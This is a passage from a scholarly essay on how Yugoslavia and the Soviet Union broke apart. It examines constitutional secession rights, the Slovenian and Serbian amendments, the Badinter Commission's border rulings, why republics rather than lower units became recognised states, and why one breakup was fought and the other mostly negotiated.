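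The Constitutional Court avoided the large questions, and most of the 8,346 cases it handled in its first twenty years had little bearing on the federal system. In one exception, in 1965, it told the federal parliament that part of Croatia's constitution conflicted with the federal one. Parliament did nothing, and nobody informed the Croatian assembly, the only body that could have corrected the text. The inaction mattered little at the time because the party could deal with the Croatian leaders directly.

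After Tito died in May 1980, the Presidency became the head of state, and its members took turns chairing it for a year each. The country was also entering a long economic crisis, which created more disputes, and nobody had the authority to settle them.

A stronger court might have helped, but the veto system made the republics suspicious of one. In 1984 the judges struck down parts of a federal law on foreign exchange by majority vote. Accetto describes how the Croatian lawyer Branko Smerdel pointed out that a majority of judges could undo a law that parliament had needed the consent of every republic and province to pass. Smerdel wondered whether Yugoslavia had finally acquired an independent court or whether someone had found a way around the veto.

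### Who had the right to leave?

Article 72 of the Soviet constitution gave union republics the right to secede. The Yugoslav texts were much vaguer. Article 1 of the 1946 *Constitution of the Federal Peoples Republic of Yugoslavia* described a community of "peoples" with a right to self-determination, "including the right of separation". The 1974 constitution mentioned the right only in its opening principles, which Yugoslav lawyers treated mainly as a guide to interpreting the articles. Some also argued that the peoples had used up this right when they chose to unite during the Second World War.

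The word "peoples" became the main problem. Croatian leaders took it to mean that the right belonged to the republics, so Croatia could leave with its existing borders. Serbian leaders said the right belonged to nations, wherever their members lived. On that reading, if the Croats left Yugoslavia, Croatia's Serbs, about 12 percent of the republic's population, could stay and keep the districts where they were a majority.

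The answer mattered a great deal because about a quarter of Yugoslavia's Serbs lived outside Serbia, mostly in Bosnia and Croatia. The two readings led to nearly the same result in Slovenia, where roughly nine in ten people were Slovenes. Neither reading covered the Albanians of Kosovo, because the constitution classed them as a "nationality" rather than a nation.

The Serbian reading fits the word "peoples" better, but Article 5 favours the Croatian reading because it barred any change to a republic's territory without that republic's consent. The same article required all the republics to agree before Yugoslavia's external borders could change, so it is doubtful whether anyone could have seceded lawfully if even one republic objected.

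### Slovenia turns against a stronger centre

In November 1986 the federal Presidency proposed modestly strengthening the centre. The federation would set common principles for taxes, railways, post and energy, and federal courts would gain some powers. A later version added common principles for schools. The republics would still run most of these fields, but under shared rules.

Slovenia's Communist leaders accepted this at first. Janíčko, who worked from party and state archives in Ljubljana and Belgrade, reports that in March 1987 all but one delegate in the Slovenian assembly voted to proceed. That month, Slovenian writers attacked the proposals as a threat to the nation's rights, but the party leaders judged that most people disagreed with the writers.

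By August they had reversed their position. Milan Kučan, who led the Slovenian party, counted more than 30 transfers of power to the centre and warned that so many together endangered the federation's basic principles. But Janíčko compared the detailed draft with the original proposal and found few significant additions. The leaders had instead changed their estimate of public opinion. A survey that June found stronger national feeling in Slovenia, and Kučan repeatedly said that he did not want people to see the party as national traitors. The leaders had also helped create the mood they were responding to. In October Kučan told colleagues that it "was not so much created by the writers as by ourselves".

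By the summer of 1988 Slovenia had about 30 objections to the draft amendments, while the other five republics and the two provinces had six in total. Because each republic and province had a veto, the others gave way to Slovenia on nearly everything important. The federation gained no new powers over schools, the army got no separate source of income, and federal law did not gain temporary priority over republic law. All eight assemblies approved the amendments that autumn. Ivan Kristan, a Slovenian judge cited by Accetto, counted about forty new areas of federal authority in them. Janíčko's account suggests that most were minor, such as surveying, though the federation gained some powers over banking.

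Kučan had meanwhile become more open to confederation, a union whose members stay sovereign and owe the centre no obedience. In late August 1988, two months after publicly rejecting the idea, he told colleagues that they should treat the choice between federation and confederation as an open question. Between those two statements, a military court in Ljubljana had tried the journalist Janez Janša and three others over a secret army document. The court held the trial in Serbo-Croatian, and large crowds protested.

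### Serbia takes control of its provinces

Serbia had a real constitutional grievance. It was the only republic with autonomous provinces, Kosovo and Vojvodina, and each could block changes to Serbia's constitution that affected the whole republic. The provinces also had their own votes in federal bodies, which they sometimes used against Serbia.

Slobodan Milošević responded by pressuring the provinces' leaders. Rallies he supported brought down the leadership of Vojvodina in October 1988 and that of Montenegro, a separate republic, in January 1989. In Kosovo, the party leaders were forced out and replaced by people he found acceptable. Albanian miners there went on strike in February 1989, and the federal Presidency imposed emergency measures.

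Serbia's assembly adopted 41 amendments to its constitution on 23 February. Several reduced the powers of the provinces, and Amendment 47 replaced their right to block future changes with a right only to give an opinion. The provinces' assemblies still had to consent to these amendments. Kosovo's did so on 23 March, but according to Accetto without the required two-thirds majority, because most of the Albanian delegates abstained.

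Slovenia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that an assembly acting under emergency rule could not have freely given up its own veto. The argument is persuasive, although the ministry was not a neutral observer and dates the emergency to 27 March, four days after the vote, which must be a mistake.

Serbia left the provinces' seats in the federation in place. It could now usually count on four of the eight votes in the Presidency: its own and those of Kosovo, Vojvodina and Montenegro. A tie was now possible because amendments in 1988 had removed the ninth seat, held by the head of the federal party. The same four units had 100 of the 220 seats in the Federal Chamber.

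In July 1990 Serbia went further and dissolved Kosovo's assembly and government. In September its new constitution took away both provinces' power to make laws. Serbia still kept the provinces' seats in the federal Presidency, although the provinces no longer had the self-government those seats were supposed to represent.

### The Slovenian amendments of September 1989

Slovenia was also revising its constitution, as every republic had to do after the federal changes of 1988. The first draft, in the spring of 1989, claimed a right of secession, but its authors took care to present the amendments as compatible with the federal constitution. That summer the assembly's drafters added provisions that were much harder to reconcile with it:

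- Only Slovenia's own authorities could declare a state of emergency there.
- Slovenian authorities had to take measures against federal acts that infringed the republic's rights.
- Slovenia would take account of its own means and needs when it paid for federal functions.

Article 206 of the federal constitution barred republic constitutions from contradicting it. The federal Presidency, government and party leadership all warned Slovenia about its proposed constitutional amendments, and on 26 September the Presidency asked for a postponement. The Slovenian assembly passed all the amendments the next day.

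Miran Potrč, the assembly's president, defended the vote by pointing to a gap in the rules. Under Article 378, the Constitutional Court issued binding decisions on ordinary laws but could give the federal parliament only an "opinion" on a republic's constitution. Parliament could discuss the opinion and take a political position, but Potrč concluded that no federal body could cancel what Slovenia had adopted. He was right about the gap, which had also left the Croatian case of 1965 unresolved. The drafters had apparently assumed that the party would deal with any republic that went too far.

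The court held a hearing on 5 December. Slovenia refused to attend, and the federal parliament, which had asked for the review, sent nobody either. On 18 January 1990 the judges found that five of the amendments at least partly violated the federal constitution. They accepted that republics had a right to secede, but held that a republic could do so only if all the others agreed. In March the federal parliament gave the republics three months to make their constitutions comply with the federal one. Slovenia's representatives denied that the parliament had the power to require this, and the dispute remained unresolved.

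Slovenia also enforced its position by banning, in November 1989, a rally that Milošević's supporters planned to hold in Ljubljana on 1 December. Similar rallies had brought down the leaders of Vojvodina and Montenegro. On 29 November Serbia responded by calling for a boycott of Slovenian goods.

### Who broke the federal order first?

Hayden regards the Slovenian amendments as the decisive break. He argues that if each republic can judge for itself whether its constitution agrees with the federal one, it can in effect repeal any federal provision it dislikes. The federal constitution then binds nobody, and disputes can end only when one side gives in or uses force. Hayden also blames Milošević for provoking Slovenia, and the drafters of the 1974 constitution for leaving a loophole the Slovenes could use. But he thinks war became inevitable after September 1989.

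Accetto, who is Slovenian, replies that this account starts too late. Serbia had altered the federal balance seven months earlier by taking away the autonomy of its two provinces, which were among the federation's eight members. Federal institutions hardly objected. The Constitutional Court found fault with minor parts of three Serbian amendments, on matters such as property sales and the use of alphabets, but did not address the provinces' loss of autonomy. Accetto adds that the logic of a federation also requires respect for the balance between the centre and its members, so Hayden cannot apply that logic to Slovenia alone.

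Accetto is right about the order of events. Hayden cites Serbia's amendments as an example of a republic properly adjusting its constitution to the federal changes, which is hard to accept given how Kosovo's assembly came to approve them. Still, Serbia's breach captured votes within the federal system, while Slovenia's denied that the system could overrule it. Any republic could copy Slovenia, but none could copy Serbia because no other republic had provinces to take over.

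Janíčko's evidence suggests that Slovenia was doing more than reacting to Milošević. Its leaders turned against the federal amendments in the summer of 1987, before Milošević defeated his main rivals in the Serbian party. Kučan was already considering confederation before the leaders of Vojvodina and Montenegro fell. But wanting a looser union was legal, and Slovenia first acted alone against the federal constitution in September 1989, after seeing what happened in Kosovo. So domestic politics probably explains why Slovenian leaders wanted looser ties, and Serbia's conduct helps to explain why they stopped waiting for the others to agree.

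Hayden also seems to date the end of federal authority too early. By his own account, central authority fell to almost nothing between the summer of 1990 and June 1991. In the meantime the republics had held elections and the ruling party had broken up.

### The party splits and the republics vote

The League of Communists of Yugoslavia opened a congress in Belgrade on 20 January 1990, two days after the court gave its opinion. The Slovenian delegates wanted to turn the party into an alliance of independent republic parties. Unlike the Chamber of Republics and Provinces, the congress decided by majority, and it rejected their proposals one after another. They walked out on 22 January. Milošević wanted to carry on without them, but the Croatian delegates refused, and the congress broke up. The party never recovered. It had been the only civilian organisation that could give orders to politicians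 in every republic.

Slovenia and Croatia held contested elections in April and May 1990, and the other four republics followed in November and December. The opposition coalition DEMOS won in Slovenia. In Croatia, Franjo Tuđman's nationalist party won a large majority of seats with about 40 percent of the vote. Neither victory was a clear mandate for independence. Hayden cites a poll from early 1990 in which most Slovenes wanted to stay in a looser Yugoslavia.

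Yugoslavia as a whole never held such an election. The federal parliament still consisted of delegates chosen under the old system, and Slovenia would not allow a direct federal vote. This hurt Ante Marković, the federal prime minister, more than anyone. In 1990 polls, he was the most popular politician in the country, and 79 percent of people supported his economic programme, as did 59 percent in Slovenia. But he had no way to turn this support into a mandate that could compete with those of the republics' new leaders.

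Hayden thinks that voters in a federal election might have behaved as Indian voters often have, backing regional parties locally and a national party at the centre. This is possible, but Marković's record gives reason to doubt it. He founded a party in the summer of 1990, too late for the Slovenian and Croatian elections, and it won few seats in the republics that voted afterwards. Many people apparently liked him but still voted for a nationalist party.

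The new governments quickly challenged federal authority. On 2 July 1990 Slovenia's assembly declared full sovereignty and put the republic's laws above federal laws, much as Estonia had done in 1988. Croatia amended its constitution on 25 July to claim political and economic sovereignty. Serbia, which had presented itself as the defender of the federation, gave its own authorities the right to act whenever federal measures harmed its interests. In May, Mihalj Kertes, a member of Serbia's presidency, had said "If the Slovenes can do it, so can we" to justify ignoring the federal constitution.

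In 1990 Serbia used its own national bank to take federal money without permission (Accetto cites an estimate of 1.4 billion dollars). This undermined Marković's attempt to control inflation and gave the Slovenian and Croatian governments another reason to leave.

In October 1990 the governments of Slovenia and Croatia proposed a confederation. Its central bodies could have done nothing without every republic's consent, so accepting the plan would have been close to accepting independence. Serbia wanted a stronger federation. Neither side could impose its preference, because any constitutional change still needed everyone's agreement.

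### Deadlock and the declarations of June 1991

The Presidency was the last federal institution that might have settled the matter. In March 1991 the army asked it to declare a state of emergency. Serbia's member, Borisav Jović, supported the request but could not get the fifth vote it needed. Bosnia's member, Bogić Bogićević, voted against it although he was a Serb, and Kosovo's member, Riza Sapunxhiu, also voted against it in the final vote. Jović announced his resignation on 15 March but soon returned. Serbia had treated Kosovo's federal seat as its own, and on 18 March its parliament dismissed Sapunxhiu over his vote and abolished Kosovo's own presidency.

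Croatia's member, Stjepan Mesić, was due to take over as chairman of the Presidency on 15 May. The handover had been a formality in earlier years, but this time Mesić received only four of the eight votes, one fewer than he needed. Serbia and its allies would not accept a chairman who they thought wanted to break up the country. Yugoslavia therefore had no functioning head of state while Slovenia and Croatia prepared to leave. Mesić became chairman on 1 July, after pressure from the European Community.

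Slovenia and Croatia had already held referendums. In Slovenia, 88.5 percent of all eligible voters chose independence on 23 December 1990, and the parliament had committed to act on the result within six months. In Croatia, about 93 percent of those who voted on 19 May 1991 supported a sovereign state that could join a confederation with other republics. Most Croatian Serbs boycotted that vote. A week earlier, Serbs in the districts their leaders controlled had voted to join Serbia and stay in Yugoslavia. The Croatian and Serb votes followed the two readings of the right to secede, and each side could claim that its own people had exercised that right.

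Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June 1991. Croatia's parliament stated that the Yugoslav constitutions had given the republic a right to secede, although the federal Constitutional Court had ruled that secession required the consent of all the others. Slovenian officials began to take over the border crossings and customs posts. The Constitutional Court continued to review Slovenia's laws and was still annulling them in 1992, after other countries had begun to recognise Slovenia as a state.

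## Why did republics become states when lower units mostly did not?

All fifteen Soviet republics and all six Yugoslav republics are now recognised states, although Serbia and Montenegro formed a single state until 2006. None of the 38 Soviet autonomous units has gained general recognition. Serbia had two provinces, Vojvodina and Kosovo. Vojvodina never tried to leave, and a little over half of the world's governments recognise Kosovo.

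The evidence that formal rank mattered is weaker than this count makes it look, because some of the 21 republics became states as a result of what others did. Kazakhstan and its neighbours became independent because Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had ended the union, and Serbia became a state by itself only because Montenegro left. Also, most autonomous units wanted only more self-government. Perhaps half a dozen lower units seriously attempted statehood, and their fate depended heavily on whose declarations of independence foreign governments accepted in 1991 and 1992.

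### The Badinter Commission

On 27 August 1991 the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, called a peace conference on Yugoslavia and created an arbitration commission to give it non-binding opinions. It became known as the Badinter Commission, after its chairman, Robert Badinter, the president of France's Constitutional Council. *Działalność Komisji Badintera w kontekście uznania państw* (Woźnica 2025) explains that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, could not take the job because it hears disputes only between states. The EC appointed three heads of constitutional courts to the commission. The Yugoslav Presidency was supposed to appoint two more members but could not agree on anyone, so the first three chose them.

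On 20 November the conference's chairman, Lord Carrington, sent the commission three questions. Pellet's *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee* reprints them with the answers.

Carrington first asked whether the republics were seceding from a Yugoslavia that still existed, as Serbia maintained, or whether Yugoslavia was falling apart. If they were seceding, the republics that stayed could keep Yugoslavia's seat at the United Nations and much of its property. The commission answered on 29 November that Yugoslavia was "in the process of dissolution". It reasoned that a federal state exists only while its central bodies represent its members and hold effective power. Four of the six republics had said they wanted independence, the federal bodies no longer represented all the members, and nobody could enforce a ceasefire. With this answer, the commission also avoided saying that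 any republic had a right to secede. Griffiths (2024) describes dissolution as partly a legal solution, meant to set the Soviet and Yugoslav cases apart from other secessions.

Serbia had supplied the other two questions, which the commission answered on 11 January 1992. One was whether the Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia had a right to self-determination. The commission said that they had the full rights of a minority, but that self-determination could not change the frontiers existing at independence unless the states concerned agreed. It suggested that the republics could agree to let these Serbs choose their nationality, so that a Serb in Croatia might become a national of Serbia while his village stayed in Croatia.

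The last question was whether the borders between Serbia and its neighbours counted as frontiers in international law. The commission said that they would become frontiers once the republics were independent. After that, only free agreement could change them, and changes made by force would have no legal effect. The commission relied on *uti possidetis*, the principle that new states keep the administrative borders they had before independence. New states had used it in Spanish America in the nineteenth century and in Africa in the twentieth. In 1986 the ICJ had applied it to the border between Burkina Faso and Mali, and had called it a general principle connected with independence "wherever it occurs". The commission also cited Article 5 of Yugoslavia's own constitution, which protected the republics' territory.

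The commission never ruled directly on whether republics or nations had the right to leave, but its answers gave Croatia the practical result it wanted.

### Was the border rule the right one?

Craven (1996) makes the most thorough criticism in *The European Community Arbitration Commission on Yugoslavia*. He points out that uti possidetis settles where the border between two new states runs, but not which territories should become states. In Spanish America, independence had already settled which territories were states, and the principle mainly stopped anyone from claiming thinly explored land as ownerless. In its first opinion, the commission found that Yugoslavia was breaking up but did not say which territories would become states. It then filled that gap with its border rule, treating the six republics as the future states and denying the same treatment to the self-declared Serb republics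 in Croatia and Bosnia.

Craven also doubts that the ICJ meant its words so broadly. Later in the 1986 judgment, the court wrote of "decolonization" where it had earlier written of independence, and one of the judges warned in a separate opinion against confusing the two. If the rule applied wherever independence occurs, a territory inside a republic could invoke it next. Pomerance, in *The Badinter Commission*, is harsher and concludes that the commission mostly misused the ICJ's case law.

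Craven's point about territories inside republics is hard to answer in the case of Kosovo. Article 5 protected the territory of the provinces as well as that of the republics, as Slovenia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs pointed out to the ICJ in 2009, but the commission mentioned only the republics. Similarly, a Soviet law of 26 April 1990 called autonomous republics "subjects" of the federation and protected their territory from changes without their consent, but reserved the right to secede for union republics. The border provisions in both countries therefore treated the two ranks much alike, and the commission needed some other reason to limit itself to the republics.

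The commission probably stopped at the republics because the EC had already done so. Woźnica shows that EC foreign ministers had ruled out forcible changes to Yugoslavia's internal borders by 6 August, before the commission was created. He also regards the commission's first opinion as premature and little more than a prediction, since a "process" of dissolution has no clear legal meaning.

Pellet defends the commission. He thinks that uti possidetis had become a universal rule, that Latin Americans and Africans were wise to adopt it, and that Europeans would be foolish to abandon it. He adds that it is less rigid than it looks, because neighbours can still move a border by agreement.

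The practical case for the rule is stronger than the legal one. Without the republic borders, the alternatives were to draw new borders around local majorities, which in much of Bosnia would have meant dividing towns, or to accept whatever line the armies reached. The republic borders were already on the map, which made them a focal point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it too. Craven himself accepts that the rule was probably the better policy in the short term. But it was still a choice, and Navari (2015), in *How the Badinter Commission on Yugoslavia laid the roots for Crimea's secession*, notes that the peacemakers of 1919 had paid little attention to the internal borders of the empires they were dividing.

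The rule made it very hard to turn conquest into legal ownership, but it did not prevent war. Serb forces already held nearly a third of Croatia, and full-scale war in Bosnia began three months after the opinion. Still, Croatia had recovered all its territory by 1998, and Bosnia kept its outer borders, although the 1995 peace gave about half of the country to a Serb entity with its own parliament and government. The rule did not help at sea, where the republics had no formal border, and Slovenia and Croatia have disputed the Bay of Piran ever since.

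### Whom foreign governments recognised

On 16 December 1991 the EC published conditions for recognising new states in eastern Europe. Applicants had to commit to democracy, minority rights, arms control and respect for existing frontiers. The EC gave the Yugoslav republics one week to apply, and four did.

The commission found that Slovenia and Macedonia met the conditions. It wanted Croatia to strengthen its protection of minorities and Bosnia to hold a referendum. On 15 January 1992 the EC recognised Slovenia and Croatia but turned down Macedonia. Before the commission reported, Germany had promised to recognise Croatia, and Greece objected to Macedonia's name because a Greek region shares it. According to Woźnica, the other members gave way to both countries because they did not want a quarrel to endanger the still unsigned treaty creating the European Union. Macedonia joined the United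 Nations only in 1993, under a provisional name.

Governments had traditionally asked whether a new state had a population, a territory, and a government in effective control of it. Rich (1993), in *Recognition of States*, shows that these criteria counted for little in 1992. Most Western governments recognised Bosnia in April, and it joined the United Nations in May, when by his account its government did not effectively control even its capital. Serb leaders had much better control of the part of Croatia they called Krajina, but got no recognition. This is good evidence that a unit's rank had an effect separate from its ability to govern.

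Kosovo's leaders also applied to the EC for recognition and promised to meet all its conditions. They had held a vote on independence in September 1991. By their figures, turnout was 87 percent, and 99.87 percent of those who took part voted yes. Only Albania recognised Kosovo, and in June 1992 the EC told Kosovo's inhabitants to seek autonomy through the peace conference.

Republic rank did not guarantee that the core republics, Russia and Serbia, would be accepted as continuing the old states. Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat on the UN Security Council with the support of ten other former republics, and foreign governments soon treated it as the same state under a new name. Serbia and Montenegro, which had formed a new Yugoslavia, also claimed to continue the old one. The other four republics objected, and Serbia was already under sanctions for its part in the Bosnian war. In September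 1992 the United Nations told the new Yugoslavia to apply as a new member, which it did only in 2000.

### The Soviet republics keep their borders

No commission ruled on the Soviet borders. In the late summer of 1991 the EC welcomed the "restoration" of Baltic sovereignty, and President George H. W. Bush announced diplomatic relations with the three states. Rich notes that both avoided the word "recognition", partly so that Croatia or Ukraine could not cite the Baltic states as a precedent. Bush recognised the other twelve republics in a single address on 25 December, hours after Gorbachev resigned. They included Georgia, where rival forces were fighting in the capital. Australia, which still asked for a working government, waited until March.

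The leaders of the republics had agreed to respect existing borders, first at Belavezha and then at Alma-Ata. Russia gave up the most by agreeing, since large Russian populations lived just across the border in northern Kazakhstan, eastern Ukraine and Crimea. But Russia also had 31 autonomous units. If Yeltsin had argued that republic borders were open to revision, the leaders of those units could have used the same argument against him.

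Estonia and Latvia had the best grounds for rejecting these borders. They held that they had never lawfully been Soviet republics, which would make their frontiers the ones Russia had accepted in the peace treaties of 1920. At the end of the Second World War, Moscow had transferred about 5 percent of Estonia's pre-war territory and 2 percent of Latvia's to the Russian republic. Neither country got this land back, and Latvia gave up its claim in a 2007 treaty. So even states that rejected their Soviet status ended up with their Soviet borders, though Russia's possession of the land must have mattered at least as much as any principle.

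### Five lower units

Tatarstan was an autonomous republic in the middle of Russia, with a parliament, a government and a large oil industry. It declared sovereignty in August 1990. In March 1992, 61 percent of those who voted agreed that it was a sovereign state and "a subject of international law". Its leaders did not push for full independence, and in 1994 they signed a treaty with Moscow that gave Tatarstan wide control over its taxes and property. A successor treaty expired in 2017, and Moscow did not renew it. In 2023 Tatarstan stopped calling its leader a president, as federal law required.

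Chechnya was the larger part of the autonomous republic of Checheno-Ingushetia. In autumn 1991 a nationalist movement under Dzhokhar Dudayev, a former Soviet general, drove out the local Soviet leadership and declared independence. Russia had little control there for three years, then invaded in December 1994 and withdrew in 1996 after losing the war. A second invasion in 1999 restored Russian rule. The only government to recognise Chechnya in that time was the Taliban's in Afghanistan, in 2000.

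Nagorno-Karabakh, an autonomous region, had fewer of the institutions of a state and lacked even a constitution. In February 1988 its council asked Moscow to transfer it from Azerbaijan to Armenia, and Moscow refused. The region proclaimed itself a republic in September 1991, and Azerbaijan abolished its autonomy two months later. Karabakh's forces won the war that followed with Armenia's help, and by 1994 they held the region and a wide belt of land around it. No member of the United Nations, not even Armenia, ever recognised the republic. Azerbaijan retook much of the territory in 2020 and the rest in September 2023, when more than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the whole remaining population, fled. The republic dissolved itself at the end of that year.

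From 1921 Abkhazia was a Soviet republic linked to Georgia by treaty, but in 1931 Stalin reduced it to an autonomous republic inside Georgia. By 1989 the Abkhaz were 18 percent of its population and Georgians were 46 percent. Abkhaz forces won a war against Georgia in 1992 and 1993 with help from Russia and the North Caucasus, and most of the Georgians fled or were driven out. In August 2008, after its own war with Georgia, Russia recognised Abkhazia and the former autonomous region of South Ossetia. Only a handful of other states have done the same.

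Kosovo had by far the most institutions of its own among the lower units. Under the 1974 constitution it had its own presidency, constitutional court and supreme court, and a seat in the federal Presidency that Serbia later used as its own. The Serbian constitution of September 1990 abolished the courts and replaced Kosovo's constitution with a statute that needed Serbia's approval. Slovenia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes that the 1990 constitution also let Serbia set the province's boundaries by ordinary law.

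Kosovo's Albanian politicians understood the importance of rank. Protesters had demanded republic status in 1981, and in July 1990 the Albanian deputies, locked out of their assembly building, declared Kosovo a republic within Yugoslavia. They asked for independence only the following year. Through the 1990s they ran unofficial schools and clinics. An armed revolt began in 1998, NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to end Serbia's campaign against the Albanians, and the United Nations then began administering the province. Kosovo declared independence again in February 2008. More than 100 states recognise it, but Serbia, Russia, China and five members of the European Union do not, and it has no seat at the United Nations.

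Navari sees the recognition of Kosovo as a break with the "first layer down" rule, under which only the units directly below the federation could become states. Governments that supported Kosovo were careful to say they were not extending the rule. Slovenia told the ICJ that Kosovo had seceded from Serbia in unique circumstances, including mass human rights violations and nine years of international administration.

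Navari also argues that Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014, followed the commission's template, since each had clear borders, a recognised autonomy and a referendum. The resemblance is real, but the commission had applied its rule only to republics and had denied any legal effect to border changes made by force. Russian troops had taken control of Crimea before the vote there.

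### How much was due to rank?

Stalin's three tests for the rank of republic favoured large, compact nations on the edge of the union, and such nations might have been more likely to become states whatever their rank. The table compares some units on these points, using the censuses of 1989 and 1991 and an official estimate for Kosovo, where most Albanians boycotted the census.

| Unit | Rank | People (millions) | Main group in the claim to statehood | Foreign border or coast by 1992 | Recognition today |
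|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Republic | 1.57 | Estonians, 62% | Yes | General |
| Kyrgyzstan | Republic | 4.26 | Kyrgyz, 52% | Yes | General |
| Montenegro | Republic | 0.62 | Montenegrins, 62% | Yes | General |
| Tatarstan | Autonomous | 3.64 | Tatars, 49% | No | None |
| Checheno-Ingushetia | Autonomous | 1.27 | Chechens, 58% | Yes | None |
| Nagorno-Karabakh | Autonomous | 0.19 | Armenians, 77% | No | None |
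| Abkhazia | Autonomous | 0.53 | Abkhaz, 18% | Yes | A few states |
| Kosovo | Autonomous | 1.96 | Albanians, over 80% | Yes | Over 100 states |

Tatarstan had more than twice as many people as Estonia, so size cannot explain why only Estonia became a state. But comparing the two shows little about whether rank mattered, because they differed in too many other ways. Estonia had a coast and had once been an independent country, and many Western governments had never accepted its annexation. Tatarstan was surrounded by the rest of Russia, and almost as many Russians as Tatars lived there.

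Chechnya and Kyrgyzstan make a more useful comparison. Once Georgia was independent, Chechnya had a foreign border too. Its people fought for independence and governed themselves for most of the 1990s. Kyrgyzstan had been an autonomous republic inside Russia until 1936, a rank Tatarstan still held, and its leaders had wanted to keep the Soviet Union. Bush recognised it on the day Gorbachev resigned. This difference in outcome is hard to explain without considering rank.

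Kosovo and Montenegro offer the closest comparison. Both bordered Albania and had a vote in the Yugoslav Presidency, and Kosovo had about three times as many people. In 2003 Serbia and Montenegro, the last two republics left in the federation, agreed a charter that allowed either to leave after three years. Montenegro voted to leave in May 2006, with 55.5 percent in favour, and within weeks Serbia had recognised it and the United Nations had admitted it. Kosovo, as a province, had no such right. Serbia would probably have resisted losing Kosovo even if it had been a republic, because many Serbs regard it as the historic heart of their nation. But a republic of Kosovo could have applied to the EC for recognition alongside Croatia in December 1991, and Serbia would have found it much harder to call Kosovo's status an internal matter.

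Rank seems to have mattered mainly because it gave governments a way to limit which units could secede. Griffiths (2015) argues in *Between Dissolution and Blood* that states usually resist secession for fear that other regions will follow, but can sometimes let go of a whole administrative category at once. Yeltsin could let the other fourteen union republics leave without conceding anything to the sixteen autonomous republics inside Russia. Foreign governments, several of which had separatists at home, also feared that secession would spread and wanted a limit.

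The end of the European empires offers a parallel. Griffiths and Wasser, in *Does Violent Secessionism Work?*, examined 315 independence movements between 1900 and 2006. From 1960 the United Nations accepted that overseas colonies had a right to independence if they were top-level administrative units. All 58 movements in such colonies succeeded, and only five of them were violent. Fewer than one in five of the 203 movements in territory adjoining the rest of the state succeeded. This gap overstates the effect of rank, because distant colonies were easier to give up, but rank still mattered under the UN rule, which excluded colonial subdivisions and peoples without a top-level unit of their own.

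The lower units that came closest to statehood had powerful foreign backers. The United States and most of the European Union supported Kosovo, and Russia supported Abkhazia. Chechnya and Nagorno-Karabakh each won a war but had no great power willing to recognise them, and both later lost everything they had won. No backer has yet obtained for a lower unit the general recognition that republics such as Turkmenistan received without needing a backer.

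Karelia might well have become an independent state in 1991 if Moscow had not demoted it from union republic in 1956, even though only a tenth of its people were Karelian by 1989. President Bush would probably have recognised it that December, along with other former Soviet republics.

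## Why was one breakup mostly negotiated and the other fought?

When Boris Yeltsin signed the Belavezha accords in December 1991, he accepted borders that left about 25 million Russians outside Russia. Slobodan Milošević refused to accept borders that would leave about two million Serbs outside Serbia, and Croatia was already at war by then. Yugoslavia's breakup killed more than 130,000 people and displaced at least two million, according to figures that Dragovic-Soso (2016) cites in a book review.

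Bunce (1999), in *Peaceful versus Violent State Dismemberment*, tries to explain the difference by adding a third case, Czechoslovakia. It was the only other communist federation in Europe, and it divided peacefully at the end of 1992.

### What the third case rules out

All three countries were federations of national republics. In each, the communist regime collapsed before the state did, and the republics became the new states. Several common explanations look weaker when the three are compared.

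Yugoslavia's breakup was fought, even though its republics were closer to being states than the Soviet republics were. Some scholars suggested that the Soviet Union ended peacefully because its republics were ready-made states, so the country could divide quickly along existing lines. By that reasoning, Yugoslavia should have separated more easily than the Soviet Union.

Explanations of the Yugoslav wars include ethnic diversity, old conflicts, republics with very different politics, leaders who campaigned on national grievances, and the many Serbs outside Serbia. The Soviet Union had the same conditions, including many Russians outside Russia, and many analysts had expected it to end violently. These conditions alone therefore do not explain why Yugoslavia's breakup was fought and the Soviet Union's was mostly negotiated.

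Bunce therefore looks for features that the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia shared and Yugoslavia lacked. She finds them in the strength of the centre, the position of the core republic and the political role of the army.

| | Soviet Union | Czechoslovakia | Yugoslavia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre before the final crisis | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Core republic's own institutions | Few | Few | Full set |
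| Core republic's influence at the centre | Great | Great | Less than its population implied |
| Army's role in domestic politics | Small | Small | Large |
| Members of the core nation in other republics | Many | Few | Many |
| Did the core republic accept the republic borders? | Yes | Yes | No |

The factors in the first four rows all match the outcome, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most or whether one alone would have been enough.

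One explanation is whom the republics had to bargain with. After Tito died, Yugoslavia's federal government had to work through the republics even to collect revenue, so nearly every dispute was between republics. The Soviet republics also wanted different things, but for most of 1990 and 1991 they had a common opponent in Mikhail Gorbachev. Russia signed treaties with several of the others, promising access to its economy in return for guarantees for their Russian minorities. Its November 1990 treaty with Ukraine recognised their existing border.

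Bunce concedes in a note that the Soviet Union had also become a confederation in practice by the end. After the August coup the republics quarreled directly with one another over debts, oil and gold, but they had been doing so for only a few months, while the Yugoslav republics had been quarreling for a decade.

### Influence without institutions

Bunce's argument is most original on the core republics. Russia lacked many of the national institutions that other Soviet republics had, and the Czech lands were in a similar position. Slovakia, for example, had its own Communist Party and academy of sciences, while the Czechs had only the Czechoslovak ones. Yet Russians and Czechs dominated the government, army and economy of their federations.

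Reformers in Moscow and Prague therefore had little reason to blame other nations for holding them down, and mostly blamed communism. Yeltsin and the Czech leader Václav Klaus wanted to replace it with a market economy and an elected government, preferably in a working federation. If the federation failed, they could still carry out their reforms in a smaller country. The reforms might even go faster without the more reluctant republics, and the core republic would inherit most of the federal government's ministries and property.

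Serbia had the same full set of institutions as Slovenia or Croatia, and it had been an independent state before 1918. Serbs were over-represented among army officers and in the secret police, but the republics had equal votes in federal bodies, so republics with far fewer people could outvote Serbia's leaders. Many Serbs believed that the communists had deliberately kept Serbia weak to keep Yugoslavia strong. *Slobodan Milošević przeciwko doktrynie „Słaba Serbia — Mocna Jugosławia” (1986–1992)* (Żurek, 2021) describes how Milošević gained support by opposing that policy.

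Serbian nationalists most wanted a more centralised Yugoslavia, but the other republics could veto that. Their second choice was a larger Serbia that included the Serb districts of Croatia and Bosnia. Milošević had the means to pursue it because he already ran a government with its own police, press and national bank. He also had much less to gain than Yeltsin from a division along republic borders, because by 1991 the Yugoslav centre had little left to inherit except the army.

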